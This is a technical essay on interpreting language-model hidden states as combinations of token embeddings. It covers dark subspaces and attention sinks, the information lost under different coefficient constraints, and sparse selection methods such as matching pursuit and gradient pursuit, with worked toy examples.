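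Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts between different texts at the same position, which left the first token unaffected because it is identical in every text. The last 5% of directions then no longer made a sudden difference to the loss. In the second, Cancedda filtered only the first token, and the sudden difference came back.

Cancedda then kept the darkest band and deleted the bands just above it. Removing 25% of all directions this way after layer 12 of the 13B model raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda describes this as low, and the generated text stayed coherent in similar tests with 10–20% removed. But the increase means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 24%.

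The choice of dictionary matters too. In the 70B model, the attention-sink vector lies in the weak directions of $W_U$ but not in those of $E$, so the same part of a hidden state can need large coefficients with one dictionary and ordinary ones with the other.

### Later evidence on context

Cancedda concluded that the main role of the dark subspace was to support attention sinks. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, tested this in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by disturbing the dark parts of every token except the first. In one experiment, they gave the models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, which the models normally copy almost perfectly. They then exchanged the dark parts between sequences over four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell nearly to zero for many choices of layers. As a control, they exchanged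 enough directions from the middle of the spectrum to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, and copying stayed largely intact. The effect was smaller in Llama.

They also gave the models passages containing a false fact and checked whether the models preferred the passage's answer to the real-world one. For comparison, they asked factual questions with no passage. This time they shuffled the dark parts among the positions of each text, in layers 20–23. The table gives the share of cases in which the model preferred the target answer:

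| Model | Task | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cities (no passage) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ConflictQA (passage) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
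| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Cities (no passage) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Qwen3-8B, 205 of the 4,096 dimensions, chosen because $W_U$ barely responds to them, strongly affect whether the model uses what it has just read. Shuffling puts wrong information into these dimensions rather than just removing what was there, which could cause part of the damage. But shrinking the hidden state's component in such dimensions also made the model use the passage less, and enlarging it made the model use the passage more, though in Llama only up to a point.

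These results are compatible with Cancedda's swap experiment. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that, for most choices of layers, disturbing the dark parts left the loss on ordinary text close to normal. The damage became obvious only on tasks that require copying or using a passage. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that the deleted directions don't matter.

### Whether low effective rank rescues the claim about token space

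One could answer the exactness proof by defining "token space" as only the r directions that the embeddings cover well. Saying that hidden states live there would then be a substantive claim, because a random vector projected onto those directions would lose part of its length. Deng and colleagues argue along these lines that latent tokens should stay within the embedding subspace, but their formal definition allows any vector in the full span of the embeddings. They also found that last-layer hidden states and token embeddings have very different distributions. That difference is a reason to convert the states into something more like embeddings, but it hardly suggests that the states were already in token space.

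Someone who claims that the r directions are enough has to delete the rest of the state and show that the model still works. Measuring how much of the state's length falls within those directions isn't sufficient, since a small part of a vector can have a large effect. In Cancedda's results, the filters that worked best kept the very weakest directions and removed stronger ones, which suggests that it is hard to choose what to delete by singular value alone.

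Experiments that limit the rank of the output matrix give mixed evidence about how many directions a model needs. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that when rank-limited output matrices were trained on the final states of frozen models, predictions got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. This suggests that much of next-token prediction can rely on a limited number of directions. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for the rank of the output matrix, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. Loss and test scores improved across the whole range, and the average score rose by 0.55 between ranks 2,048 and 4,096. They attribute the gains mainly to better training signals passing back through the matrix, so these results don't show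 that a finished model needs every direction. Neither experiment removes anything from the hidden states in the middle layers, where later blocks could still use it.

Even a successful deletion test would show only that the states fit into r dimensions. As with the full projection, shuffling the word labels would not change the result.

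## Which limits on the coefficients make the projection lose information

The exactness proof allows the coefficients to be any real numbers. For GPT-2 Small, that means a list of 50,257 positive and negative numbers, which is no easier to read than the hidden state. Researchers therefore rule out negative coefficients, require the coefficients to be the weights of an average, or allow only a few tokens.

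Limiting the coefficients can change a state, so that its reconstruction differs from the original $h$, and it can merge states, so that different ones get the same reconstruction. Only merging loses information. But the later layers receive the reconstruction, so changing a state can change the model's output even if someone could recover $h$ from the reconstruction.

### Non-negative coefficients

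One reason to allow only coefficients of zero or more is that a coefficient of −2 for "tax" is hard to interpret. The vectors these combinations can produce form a cone with its tip at the origin. With "cat" = (1, 0), "tax" = (0, 1) and "blue" = (1, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are non-negative. The state (3, 1) is inside the cone, so projection leaves it unchanged. The states (3, −1) and (3, −2) are outside it and have the same nearest point in the cone, (3, 0), so projection loses the difference between them.

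If we add a fourth token, "snow" = (−1, −1), the vectors for "cat", "tax" and "snow" sum to zero, so adding one of each doesn't change the state. The state (3, −1) is 3 "cat" − 1 "tax". Adding one of each token gives 4 "cat" + 1 "snow", which has no negative coefficients.

The same method works in any number of dimensions if the token vectors surround the origin, meaning that every direction has a positive dot product with at least one of them. Some list of strictly positive coefficients $n$ then gives $Dn = 0$. Adding a large enough multiple of $n$ to any exact solution makes every coefficient positive without changing the vector. If the token vectors don't surround the origin, some direction $x$ has no positive dot product with any of them, and so none with any non-negative combination of them. Since $x \cdot x$ is positive, no such combination can equal $x$.

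For random vectors, Wendel's theorem gives the probability that they fail to surround the origin. Take V independent vectors in d dimensions from a continuous distribution in which each vector is as likely as its opposite. The probability that they all lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{V-1}} \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} \binom{V-1}{j}$$

This is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in V − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half when V = 2d. For GPT-2 Small, the probability of fewer than 768 heads in 50,256 tosses is about $10^{-13{,}400}$. Even CodeLlama-34B, with only about four tokens per dimension, is far above the two per dimension at which the probability is one half. If real embeddings were like random vectors, banning negative coefficients would almost certainly lose no information.

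Real embeddings break the theorem's assumption because they share a large common component. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports the ratio of the mean embedding's length to the average length of an embedding, for models trained with 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The ratio was between 0.40 and 0.82 with Adam, the usual training algorithm. It would be about 0.004 for independent random vectors centred on the origin.

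Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trace the shift to how Adam scales its updates. At each prediction, the gradient pulls the correct token's output vector towards $h$ and pushes all the output vectors away from $h$ in proportion to their predicted probabilities. These changes add up to zero, so plain gradient descent does not move the mean of the vectors. Adam divides each token's update by the typical size of that token's past gradients. This makes the updates for rare tokens relatively large, so the changes no longer cancel. When they gave all tokens the same divisor, the ratio fell to between 0.01 and 0.14.

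A shift of this size can easily put every token on one side of the origin. Suppose each token vector has length 1 and consists of a common part of length 0.5 plus a random part spread evenly over 768 dimensions. The random part typically contributes about 0.03 along the direction of the mean, so a token would be on the other side only if its deviation were 16 times the typical one. All the vectors would lie at about 60° to the mean, and a state perpendicular to the mean would lose at least about a quarter of its squared length. A state pointing directly away from the mean would lose everything, because its best non-negative approximation is the zero vector.

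Requiring non-negative coefficients seems to be a real restriction in GPT-2 Small. The direction with the largest singular value of its embedding matrix nearly coincides with the mean embedding, and all the token embeddings have dot products of the same sign with that direction.

In other models, a large mean doesn't guarantee that all the token vectors lie on one side of the origin, because a few unusual tokens on the far side can be enough to surround it. A quick check is to take the dot product of every token vector with the mean. If all are positive, the vectors lie on one side. If some are negative, another direction may still separate the vectors from the origin, and linear programming can search for one. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) uses linear programming for a related question, whether any hidden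 state gives a particular token the top score. Its exact method needs one program per token and was slow for vocabularies above about 1,000, so the researchers first ran a fast search that answered the question for most tokens. Testing the cone takes only one program for the whole vocabulary.

The answer can also depend on which matrix supplies the dictionary. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) attributes the shift to the output vectors rather than the input vectors, so in an untied model the columns of $E$ might surround the origin while the rows of $W_U$ don't. The paper also proposes subtracting the mean row of $W_U$ from every row during training, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The rows then sum to zero, so adding the same large number to every coefficient makes them all positive without changing the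 reconstruction. Positive coefficients can therefore reconstruct every hidden state, as long as the rows still span the space.

So banning negative coefficients can lose information in one model but not in another that makes identical predictions. In the centred model, where the ban loses nothing, one of the exact answers gives every token in the vocabulary a positive coefficient, which is hardly more readable than before.

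### Token mixtures

In a token mixture the coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. If they must sum to one but can be negative, the projection loses no information unless all the embeddings lie in one hyperplane (a flat set of d − 1 dimensions that need not pass through the origin). In the toy model with three tokens, for example, 3 "blue" − 2 "tax" equals (3, 1) exactly. With both requirements, the mixture can exactly represent only hidden states in the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the embeddings. In the toy model, this is the triangle with the three embeddings as its corners.

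One way to turn $h$ into a mixture is to take the nearest point in the hull, but this moves many different states to the same point. No point in the hull is longer than the longest embedding, so every state longer than that is outside the hull and moves to its boundary. In the toy model, (3, 1) and (5, 2) both move to (1, 1), the embedding of "blue".

The softmax mixture from the first section also lands in the hull, but it behaves differently. With tied weights, and with $h$ again standing for the normalised state, it is the gradient of a log-sum-exp function:

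$$F(h) = \ln \sum_{t=1}^{V} e^{E_t \cdot h}, \qquad \nabla F(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{V} p_t E_t = E\,\mathrm{softmax}(E^{\top}h) = m$$

Here $p_t$ is the softmax probability of token t. The second derivative of $F$ along a direction $x$ is

$$x^{\top}\nabla^2 F(h)\,x = \sum_{t=1}^{V} p_t\,(x\cdot E_t - x\cdot m)^2$$

This is the variance of the dot products $x \cdot E_t$ when tokens are drawn with probabilities $p_t$. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the variance is zero only if all the embeddings have the same dot product with $x$. They would then all lie in one hyperplane.

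If the token embeddings don't all lie in one hyperplane, different hidden states always give different softmax mixtures. For two different states $h$ and $h'$, consider the dot product of the mixture with $h' - h$ as the state moves in a straight line from $h$ to $h'$. Its rate of change is the variance of the embeddings' dot products with $h' - h$, weighted by the softmax probabilities. This variance is positive, so the dot product rises all the way, and the mixture at $h'$ can't equal the mixture at $h$.

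Full rank alone doesn't guarantee that the mixture preserves all the information in $h$. If the only tokens are "cat" = (1, 0) and "tax" = (0, 1), the embeddings span the plane, so the full projection is exact. But both embeddings lie on one line, and the mixture depends only on the difference between the two coordinates of $h$, so the states (1, 0) and (2, 1) give the same mixture. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) proves an equivalent condition that is easy to check. When one token's vector is subtracted from all the others, d of the differences must be linearly independent. This requires at least d + 1 tokens, and ordinary language models have many times that number.

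Statisticians know this result from exponential families, a class of probability distributions in which $F$ is the log-partition function. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the gradient formula and the one-to-one property. *Gradient-free optimization via integration* (2024) restates a theorem by Wainwright and Jordan that also identifies the reachable set. Here, the theorem implies that every point strictly inside the hull is the mixture of exactly one $h$.

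To recover $h$ from $m$, one can find the $x$ that maximises $x \cdot m - F(x)$, the standard inverse described in *Homeomorphic-Invariance of EM* (2020). The three-token model allows a shortcut. The state (3, 1) gives "cat", "tax" and "blue" the scores 3, 1 and 4, so the probabilities are 0.2595, 0.0351 and 0.7054, and the mixture is (0.9649, 0.7405). Someone who sees only those two numbers can work backwards:

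1. Only "tax" has a zero in the first coordinate, so its probability is 1 − 0.9649 = 0.0351. In the same way, "cat" has 1 − 0.7405 = 0.2595, and the remaining 0.7054 belongs to "blue".
2. The scores of "blue" and "tax" differ by the first coordinate of $h$, which is ln(0.7054/0.0351) = 3.
3. The scores of "blue" and "cat" differ by the second coordinate, which is ln(0.7054/0.2595) = 1.

A real model has far more than d + 1 tokens, so many lists of weights give the same $m$, but softmax can produce only one of them from a hidden state.

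This limit on the lists still leaves a lot of freedom for the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi prove that, with suitable token vectors, two dimensions are enough to get the most likely token right and match its probability to any precision. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) derives bounds for the top m tokens and shows that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for rather large m. So being able to put suitable weights on the most likely tokens doesn't show that training has arranged the token vectors in a special way.

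Recovering $h$ is not evidence of readable structure, just as the exactness of the full projection is not. Recovery also does not mean that the next layer can use $m$ in place of $h$. The layer's weights are suited to vectors like $h$ unless the model has been trained to work with mixtures.

### Untied weights, normalisation and rounding

With untied weights the mixture is $E\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$, and the proof fails because the probabilities are computed from the output vectors but used to average the input vectors. For example, a model with d = 1 could have three tokens with output vectors −1, 0 and 1 and input vectors 1, 0 and 1. The states 1 and −1 then give different token probabilities but the same mixture, 0.755.

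A real untied model need not merge states in this way. Small changes of $h$ in every direction remain visible in $m$ wherever the d by d matrix

$$\sum_{t=1}^{V} p_t\,(E_t - m)\,(W_t - \bar{w})^{\top}$$

has full rank, where $W_t$ is token t's output vector and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the output vectors with weights $p_t$. A matrix of this size would usually have full rank, but that only rules out merging between nearby states. Distant states could still share a mixture, as they do in the example.

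Normalisation loses a little information whatever the weights are, because the mixture can determine at most the normalised state. In GPT-2 Small, normalisation removes two of the original state's 768 degrees of freedom, its length and the mean of its coordinates. The learned factors $g_i$ cause no further loss unless one of them is zero.

Gemma models are an exception among models with tied weights, because they flatten extreme scores before softmax. Gemma 2 replaces each score $l$ by $c \tanh(l/c)$, with $c = 30$ by default (Stollenwerk et al.). The mixture is then no longer the gradient of $F$, so the proof doesn't apply.

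Rounding can lose much more information. When one token has nearly all the probability, the variance in the second derivative is tiny, so large changes in $h$ hardly move $m$. In the toy model, the state (12, 4) gives the mixture (0.999994, 0.982). In bfloat16, the first number rounds to exactly 1. The same happens for any first coordinate above about 6.2, so states that differ only in how far above 6.2 that coordinate is can't be told apart. The second coordinate can still be recovered, but as 3.92 instead of 4.

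Rounding can also erase differences between the scores. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with eleven tokens, one with a score of 128.5 and the others with 128. The top token should get a probability of 0.142, but if its score rounds to 128, it gets 0.091, the same as the rest. Subtracting the mean output vector reduces this risk when it makes the scores smaller.

### At most k tokens

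If only k tokens may have non-zero coefficients, any k tokens span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the reachable states are the union of these subspaces. In the three-token model with k = 1, this union is three lines through the origin, and the state (3, 1) is on none of them. The nearest point on these lines is 3 "cat", which captures 90% of the state's squared length, while the best multiple of "blue" captures 80%. The states (3, −1) and (3, 0.5) are also projected to 3 "cat".

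A subspace with fewer than d dimensions has zero volume, and so does any finite union of such subspaces. This means that when k is less than d, a random state has probability zero of being an exact combination of k token embeddings, however large the vocabulary is. If the coefficients must also be non-negative, each subspace shrinks to a cone. The paper that introduced the Jacobian lens defines its J-space using sparse non-negative combinations of this kind.

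Once k reaches d, the limit on the number of tokens has no effect if the dictionary has full rank, because d linearly independent token embeddings can rebuild every state. Requiring non-negative coefficients barely changes this threshold. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the cone of a set of vectors in d dimensions is a non-negative combination of at most d of them, and any point in their convex hull is a mixture of at most d + 1.

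The proof removes one token at a time. For example, 2.5 "cat" + 0.5 "tax" + 0.5 "blue" equals (3, 1) and uses three tokens in two dimensions. More than d vectors are always linearly dependent, and here "cat" + "tax" − "blue" is zero. Subtracting half of that leaves 2 "cat" + 1 "blue", with the same sum and no negative coefficient. In general, one subtracts the zero combination until the first coefficient reaches zero, and repeats this until only d tokens remain. (For a mixture the subtraction must also preserve the sum of the coefficients, which is why one more token may be necessary.)

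If GPT-2 Small's token vectors surrounded the origin, 768 tokens with positive coefficients would be enough to rebuild any vector, including noise. The choice of tokens would depend on the state, whereas with signed coefficients a single set of 768 works for every state. A softmax mixture gives all 50,257 tokens some weight, but the same vector can be written exactly as a mixture of at most 769. The claim that a few hundred tokens can approximate the states of a model this narrow is therefore close to one that is true of every vector.

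Zero volume doesn't tell us how close the reachable set comes to a typical state, and for that the number of possible choices matters. Ten tokens out of 50,257 allow

$$\log_2 \binom{50{,}257}{10} \approx 134 \text{ bits}$$

of selection, or about $3 \times 10^{40}$ different sets. With each coefficient stored in 16 bits, the coefficients add 160 bits, for a total of about 294. A state of 768 numbers at the same precision takes up 12,288 bits. Many different states must therefore share a reconstruction, though real states may use only a small part of the 12,288 bits.

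The count also limits how well ten tokens can approximate noise. Ten tokens fixed in advance capture on average 10/768, or 1.3%, of a random vector's squared length. Choosing the best ten for each vector captures much more, but any one set of ten captures a large share for only a tiny fraction of random vectors. Multiplying that fraction by the number of sets gives an upper bound on the fraction of random vectors that have any such set. For any dictionary of 50,257 vectors, the best ten capture more than 27% of the squared length for fewer than one random vector in 40,000.

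With 100 tokens, the choice of tokens alone gives about 1,037 bits, and the same argument rules out only shares above roughly 93%. That is the upper limit for an ideal dictionary, and real embeddings would probably do much worse because they have a large common component. Still, in a model of width 768, a high share at k = 100 is much weaker evidence of structure than the same share at k = 10.

The table assumes a dictionary of full rank and exact arithmetic.

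| Restriction | Reachable set | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | the whole space | none |
| Non-negative, token vectors surround the origin | the whole space | none |
| Non-negative, token vectors all on one side | a cone | states outside the cone move to its boundary, and many merge |
| Nearest token mixture | the convex hull | states outside the hull move to its boundary, and many merge |
| Softmax mixture, tied weights | the interior of the hull | the state moves, but its normalised form is recoverable if the embeddings don't all lie in one hyperplane and the model doesn't flatten its scores |
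| Softmax mixture, untied weights | part of the hull of the input embeddings | the state moves, and different states may merge |
| At most k tokens, k below d | a union of subspaces with zero volume | almost every state moves, and many merge |
| At most k tokens, k at least d | the whole space | none |

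## How the k tokens are chosen

Trying every set of k tokens would find the best one, but there are far too many sets to try. Finding the best set is NP-hard, as Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* notes, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Researchers use shortcuts instead, and "the top k tokens" can mean the result of almost any of them. The inputs are always the state $h$, a dictionary $D$ and the number k. But different shortcuts can return different tokens, and even with the same tokens they can return different vectors. The comparisons below use the share of the squared length of $h$ that a reconstruction $\hat h$ captures:

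$$1 - \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

### Ranking the tokens once

The simplest procedure scores every token by the dot product of its vector with $h$ and keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. This truncated readout returns tokens and scores but no vector.

Long token vectors have an advantage in this ranking. In the toy model with "cat" = (1, 0), "tax" = (0, 1) and "blue" = (1, 1), the state h = (3, 1) gives "blue" the highest score, although "cat" alone captures 90% of the squared length and "blue" alone only 80%. "Blue" scores 4 against 3 for "cat" only because its vector is $\sqrt2$ times as long. For a single token $D_t$, the best coefficient is $(h \cdot D_t)/\lVert D_t \rVert^2$, and the share captured is

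$$\frac{(h \cdot D_t)^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2\, \lVert D_t \rVert^2} = \cos^2\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two vectors. So the token with the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, is always the best single token for rebuilding $h$. Raw dot products are still the right choice for asking what the model would predict, because the model uses them itself.

Another procedure keeps the k tokens with the highest softmax probabilities and divides each probability by their sum, so that the weights add up to one. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so ranking by raw score would select the same tokens. The output is now a vector, the weighted average of the k embeddings. For h = (3, 1) and k = 2, the weights are 0.73 for "blue" and 0.27 for "cat", and the average is (1, 0.73). This captures only 59% of the squared length of h, although twice the "cat" embedding plus the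 "blue" embedding equals h exactly. A weighted average of embeddings can't be longer than the longest of them, so it can't rebuild a state that is longer than that.

A least-squares fit fixes the coefficients. Put the chosen token vectors into a matrix $D_S$ with k columns. If they are linearly independent, the best coefficients are

$$c_S = (D_S^{\top} D_S)^{-1} D_S^{\top} h$$

For "blue" and "cat" the fit returns the exact coefficients, 1 and 2. With tied weights, choosing tokens by dot product or by probability gives the same set. In an untied model, a token that scores high with $W_U$ may be of little use if the fit uses its vector from $E$.

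These steps take little compute. The dot products take V times d multiplications, or 38.6 million for GPT-2 Small, and fitting ten tokens adds fewer than 100,000.

But fitting the coefficients can't make up for a bad choice of tokens. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings "dog" = (1, 0, 0), "Dog" = (0.99, 0.14, 0) and "rain" = (0, 0, 1), and the hidden state is h = (2, 0, 1). The dot products are 2, 1.98 and 1, so the top two tokens are "dog" and "Dog", which are nearly the same vector. The best fit with them is 2 "dog" + 0 "Dog", which captures 80% of h's squared length. The remaining 20% lies along "rain", which ranked third. Ranking by cosine, which ignores embedding length, selects the same two tokens because it also scores each token without considering the others.

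### Matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses tokens one at a time and looks at what the earlier ones have left unexplained.

1. Start with the residual $r = h$ and no tokens.
2. Find the token whose vector has the largest dot product with $r$, ignoring the sign, and add it to the set.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen tokens to $h$ by least squares.
4. Set $r$ to $h$ minus the new reconstruction, and go back to step 2 until there are k tokens.

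With h = (2, 0, 1), the algorithm first selects "dog" with a coefficient of 2, which leaves the residual (0, 0, 1). The residual's dot product is now 0 with "dog" and 1 with "rain", so the algorithm selects "rain" next, and the reconstruction is exact. These two tokens capture 100%, compared with 80% for the top two in the ranking.

The refit makes the residual perpendicular to every chosen vector, so the algorithm never selects the same token twice, and near-copies of a chosen token usually drop far down the list. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses this perpendicularity to remove distracting concepts from text vectors. Plain matching pursuit doesn't refit the earlier coefficients. Google DeepMind's post explains that its residual is therefore perpendicular to the latest vector but not necessarily to the earlier ones, because token vectors overlap.

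The post's pseudocode for plain matching pursuit uses the dot product as the coefficient, which is correct only for vectors of length 1. The state (3, 1) has a dot product of 4 with "blue", but subtracting 4 times "blue" leaves (−1, −3), which is as long as the original state. Dividing the dot product by the squared length of "blue" gives the correct coefficient, 2. Even with a refit, raw dot products in step 2 favour long vectors, so if the main goal is a good reconstruction, it is better to scale the token vectors to the same length first.

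Crossing chosen tokens off the list without subtracting their vectors would select "dog" and then "Dog" in the example, just as the ranking does. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used a baseline of this kind to break down the weights of single neurons in Gemma 2 2B, and the baseline performed at or below chance. Neuron weights aren't hidden states, but the procedure has the same weakness with both.

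Matching pursuit searches the whole dictionary k times. Choosing ten tokens in GPT-2 Small takes 386 million multiplications per state, roughly three times as many as the model uses to process that position. The refit takes less computation. In *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025) keep it small by storing a version of each chosen vector made perpendicular to the earlier ones, so adding a token only requires subtracting its overlap with the stored vectors. On one H100 GPU, they approximated about 41,000 vectors in 38 seconds with k = 8 and in 74 seconds with k = 32.

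### Gradient pursuit with non-negative coefficients

Exact least-squares solvers work through a sequence of small dependent steps, which suits graphics processors poorly. Gradient pursuit replaces the exact refit with a single approximate step. The version in Google DeepMind's post also bans negative coefficients, and each round works like this:

1. Compute the dot product of the residual $r$ with every token vector, and add the token with the largest one to the set. Signs count here, since a token that points away from $r$ would need a negative coefficient.
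2. Make a list $g$ that contains these dot products for the chosen tokens and zero for all the others. This is the direction in which changing the coefficients reduces the error fastest.
3. Add $\alpha g$ to the coefficients, where the step size $\alpha$ reduces the error as much as possible along that direction:

$$\alpha = \frac{(Dg) \cdot r}{\lVert Dg \rVert^2}$$

4. Set any negative coefficient to zero and recompute the residual.

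The toy state (3, 1) shows what the approximation loses. With raw dot products, the first round selects "blue" with a coefficient of 2 and leaves (1, −1). The second selects "cat" with a coefficient of 1. The dot product of "blue" with (1, −1) is zero, so its coefficient stays at 2, and the reconstruction is (3, 2). This captures 90%, while an exact refit of the same two tokens captures everything. A third round selects "cat" again, lowers "blue" to 1.5 and reaches 95%. Three rounds can therefore return only two tokens, although such repeats are rare in practice, according to the post.

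*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses gradient pursuit to break hidden states into Jacobian-lens vectors, and reports that this typically gives a less redundant set than taking the k vectors with the highest dot products. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses the same kind of dictionary on open models but refits the coefficients exactly, with non-negative least squares. It stops at 10 or 16 tokens, or earlier if no token has a positive dot product with the residual. The selected tokens aren't always readable. In Gemma 3 27B, the leading ones were a mix of grammar terms such as "noun" and "pronoun" and what the paper calls tokenizer noise.

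The table compares the procedures on both examples with k = 2 and raw dot products. Any two of the three toy tokens can rebuild (3, 1), so a score of 100% in that column doesn't show that a procedure chose its tokens well, and any lower score is due to the coefficients alone.

| Procedure | Output | Searches of the dictionary | Share of (3, 1) | Share of (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dot products | k tokens with scores | 1 | no vector | no vector |
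| Highest probabilities, renormalised | average of k embeddings | 1 | 59% | 60% |
| Either ranking, then least squares | closest point for those k tokens | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | k tokens with signed coefficients | k | 100% | 100% |
| Non-negative gradient pursuit | at most k tokens with positive coefficients | k | 90% | 100% |

Experiments with sparse autoencoders suggest that the choice of algorithm also matters in real models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of directions for a model's hidden states, and its encoder chooses among them in one pass, much as a ranking does. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves that such an encoder can't always find the right sparse coefficients, even in cases that a better algorithm can solve. When Google DeepMind replaced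 the encoder with gradient pursuit, the reconstructions generally preserved more of the language model's performance for the same number of directions. Gradient pursuit did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size.

A better reconstruction isn't necessarily a better account of what the model does. According to the post, Anthropic's researchers worried that a powerful search may find combinations the network doesn't use, since the network is unlikely to run an iterative search. The comparison with the encoder gives this worry some support. For the feature the team plotted, the two methods agreed well when it was strongly active, but their weak activations were barely correlated. If token dictionaries behave similarly, the few tokens with large coefficients deserve more trust than the rest of the list.

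### Coherence and recovery guarantees

Matching pursuit can also choose badly. For example, suppose "salt" = (1, 0, 0), "pepper" = (0, 1, 0) and "seasoning" = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), all of length 1, and the state is h = (1, 1, 0), or "salt" + "pepper". Their dot products with h are 1, 1 and 1.33, so the algorithm picks "seasoning" first. It then adds "salt" or "pepper" and captures 90% of the squared length, although "salt" and "pepper" together capture all of it. The share that a greedy algorithm captures is only a lower bound on what the best k tokens could capture, so a low share doesn't prove that no good set exists.

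There are conditions under which this can't happen. They depend on the coherence of the dictionary, which is the largest cosine, ignoring signs, between any two of its vectors:

$$\mu = \max_{s \neq t} \frac{|D_s \cdot D_t|}{\lVert D_s \rVert\, \lVert D_t \rVert}$$

Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and $h$ is an exact combination of k of them, the largest coefficient having size b. The token with that coefficient has a dot product with $h$ of at least $b(1 - (k-1)\mu)$ in size, because each of the other k − 1 tokens can cancel at most $b\mu$ of it. A token outside the combination can reach at most $bk\mu$. The algorithm therefore selects a token from the combination whenever

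$$1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

After the refit, the residual is still a combination of the same k tokens, so the argument applies again, and the algorithm rebuilds $h$ exactly in at most k steps. The coherence has to be below 0.33 for two tokens and below 0.053 for ten. In the example, "salt" and "seasoning" have a cosine of 0.67, which is above both limits.

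Token vocabularies violate this condition because they contain many versions of the same word. Most tokenizers store a word with a leading space and without one as two entries, and "The", "the" and "THE" are usually separate entries too. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) counts up to six forms of a single word. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) reports the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of models. In many of them, most pairs were close to perpendicular, but a tail of pairs had high cosines, largely from groups such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Some tokens were the nearest neighbour of more than ten of their own variants.

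Guha summarises each model by the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, which is 0.055 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.25 for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.40 for Gemma 2 9B. Coherence is the maximum over all pairs, so it must be higher. Llama's figure is already above the limit for ten tokens, and Gemma's is above the limit for two. The tokens "dog" and "Dog" have a cosine of 0.99, and a pair that similar limits the guarantee to k = 1.

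Removing duplicates wouldn't restore the guarantee. No set of 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions has a coherence below about 0.036, so the condition could never cover more than 14 tokens in GPT-2 Small. Random vectors would have a coherence of about 0.22, which would limit the guarantee to two tokens. Other guarantees rely on the restricted isometry property, which requires every small set of dictionary vectors to be nearly perpendicular, so a single pair of near-duplicates violates it too. All these theorems also assume that $h$ is at least close to a combination of a few tokens, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out.

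The algorithm can work without a guarantee, as it did when it found "dog" and "rain" despite the near-duplicate. The main problem is that the list becomes harder to interpret, because a small change in the state can change which variant is chosen. If the second coordinate of the state (2, 0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.15, the first choice changes from "dog" to "Dog". Merging variants before the search would make the list more stable, but it would sometimes merge tokens with different uses. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) checked 100 random pairs that differed only in a leading space and found that 53% had highly similar meanings in the contexts examined. In many of the others, one token was a word such as "he" and its partner was a fragment of an unrelated word, such as the "he" in "breathe".

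The dictionary may matter more than the method used to search it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* separated the two for sparse autoencoders and found that the learned dictionary was the limiting factor, because its directions were substantially wrong.

### Rebuilding the embeddings of missing tokens

Goddard and Fernandes Neto tested matching pursuit on real token embeddings to give a model a new tokenizer without training it. The new vocabulary comes from a donor model and includes tokens for which the receiving model has no embeddings. For each missing token, they approximate the donor's embedding as a weighted sum of the donor's embeddings of k tokens that both models share, then apply the same weights to the receiving model's embeddings of those k tokens. Shared tokens keep their original embeddings. The method relies on the two embedding spaces being roughly rotated copies of each other,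 an assumption they support with earlier research but don't prove.

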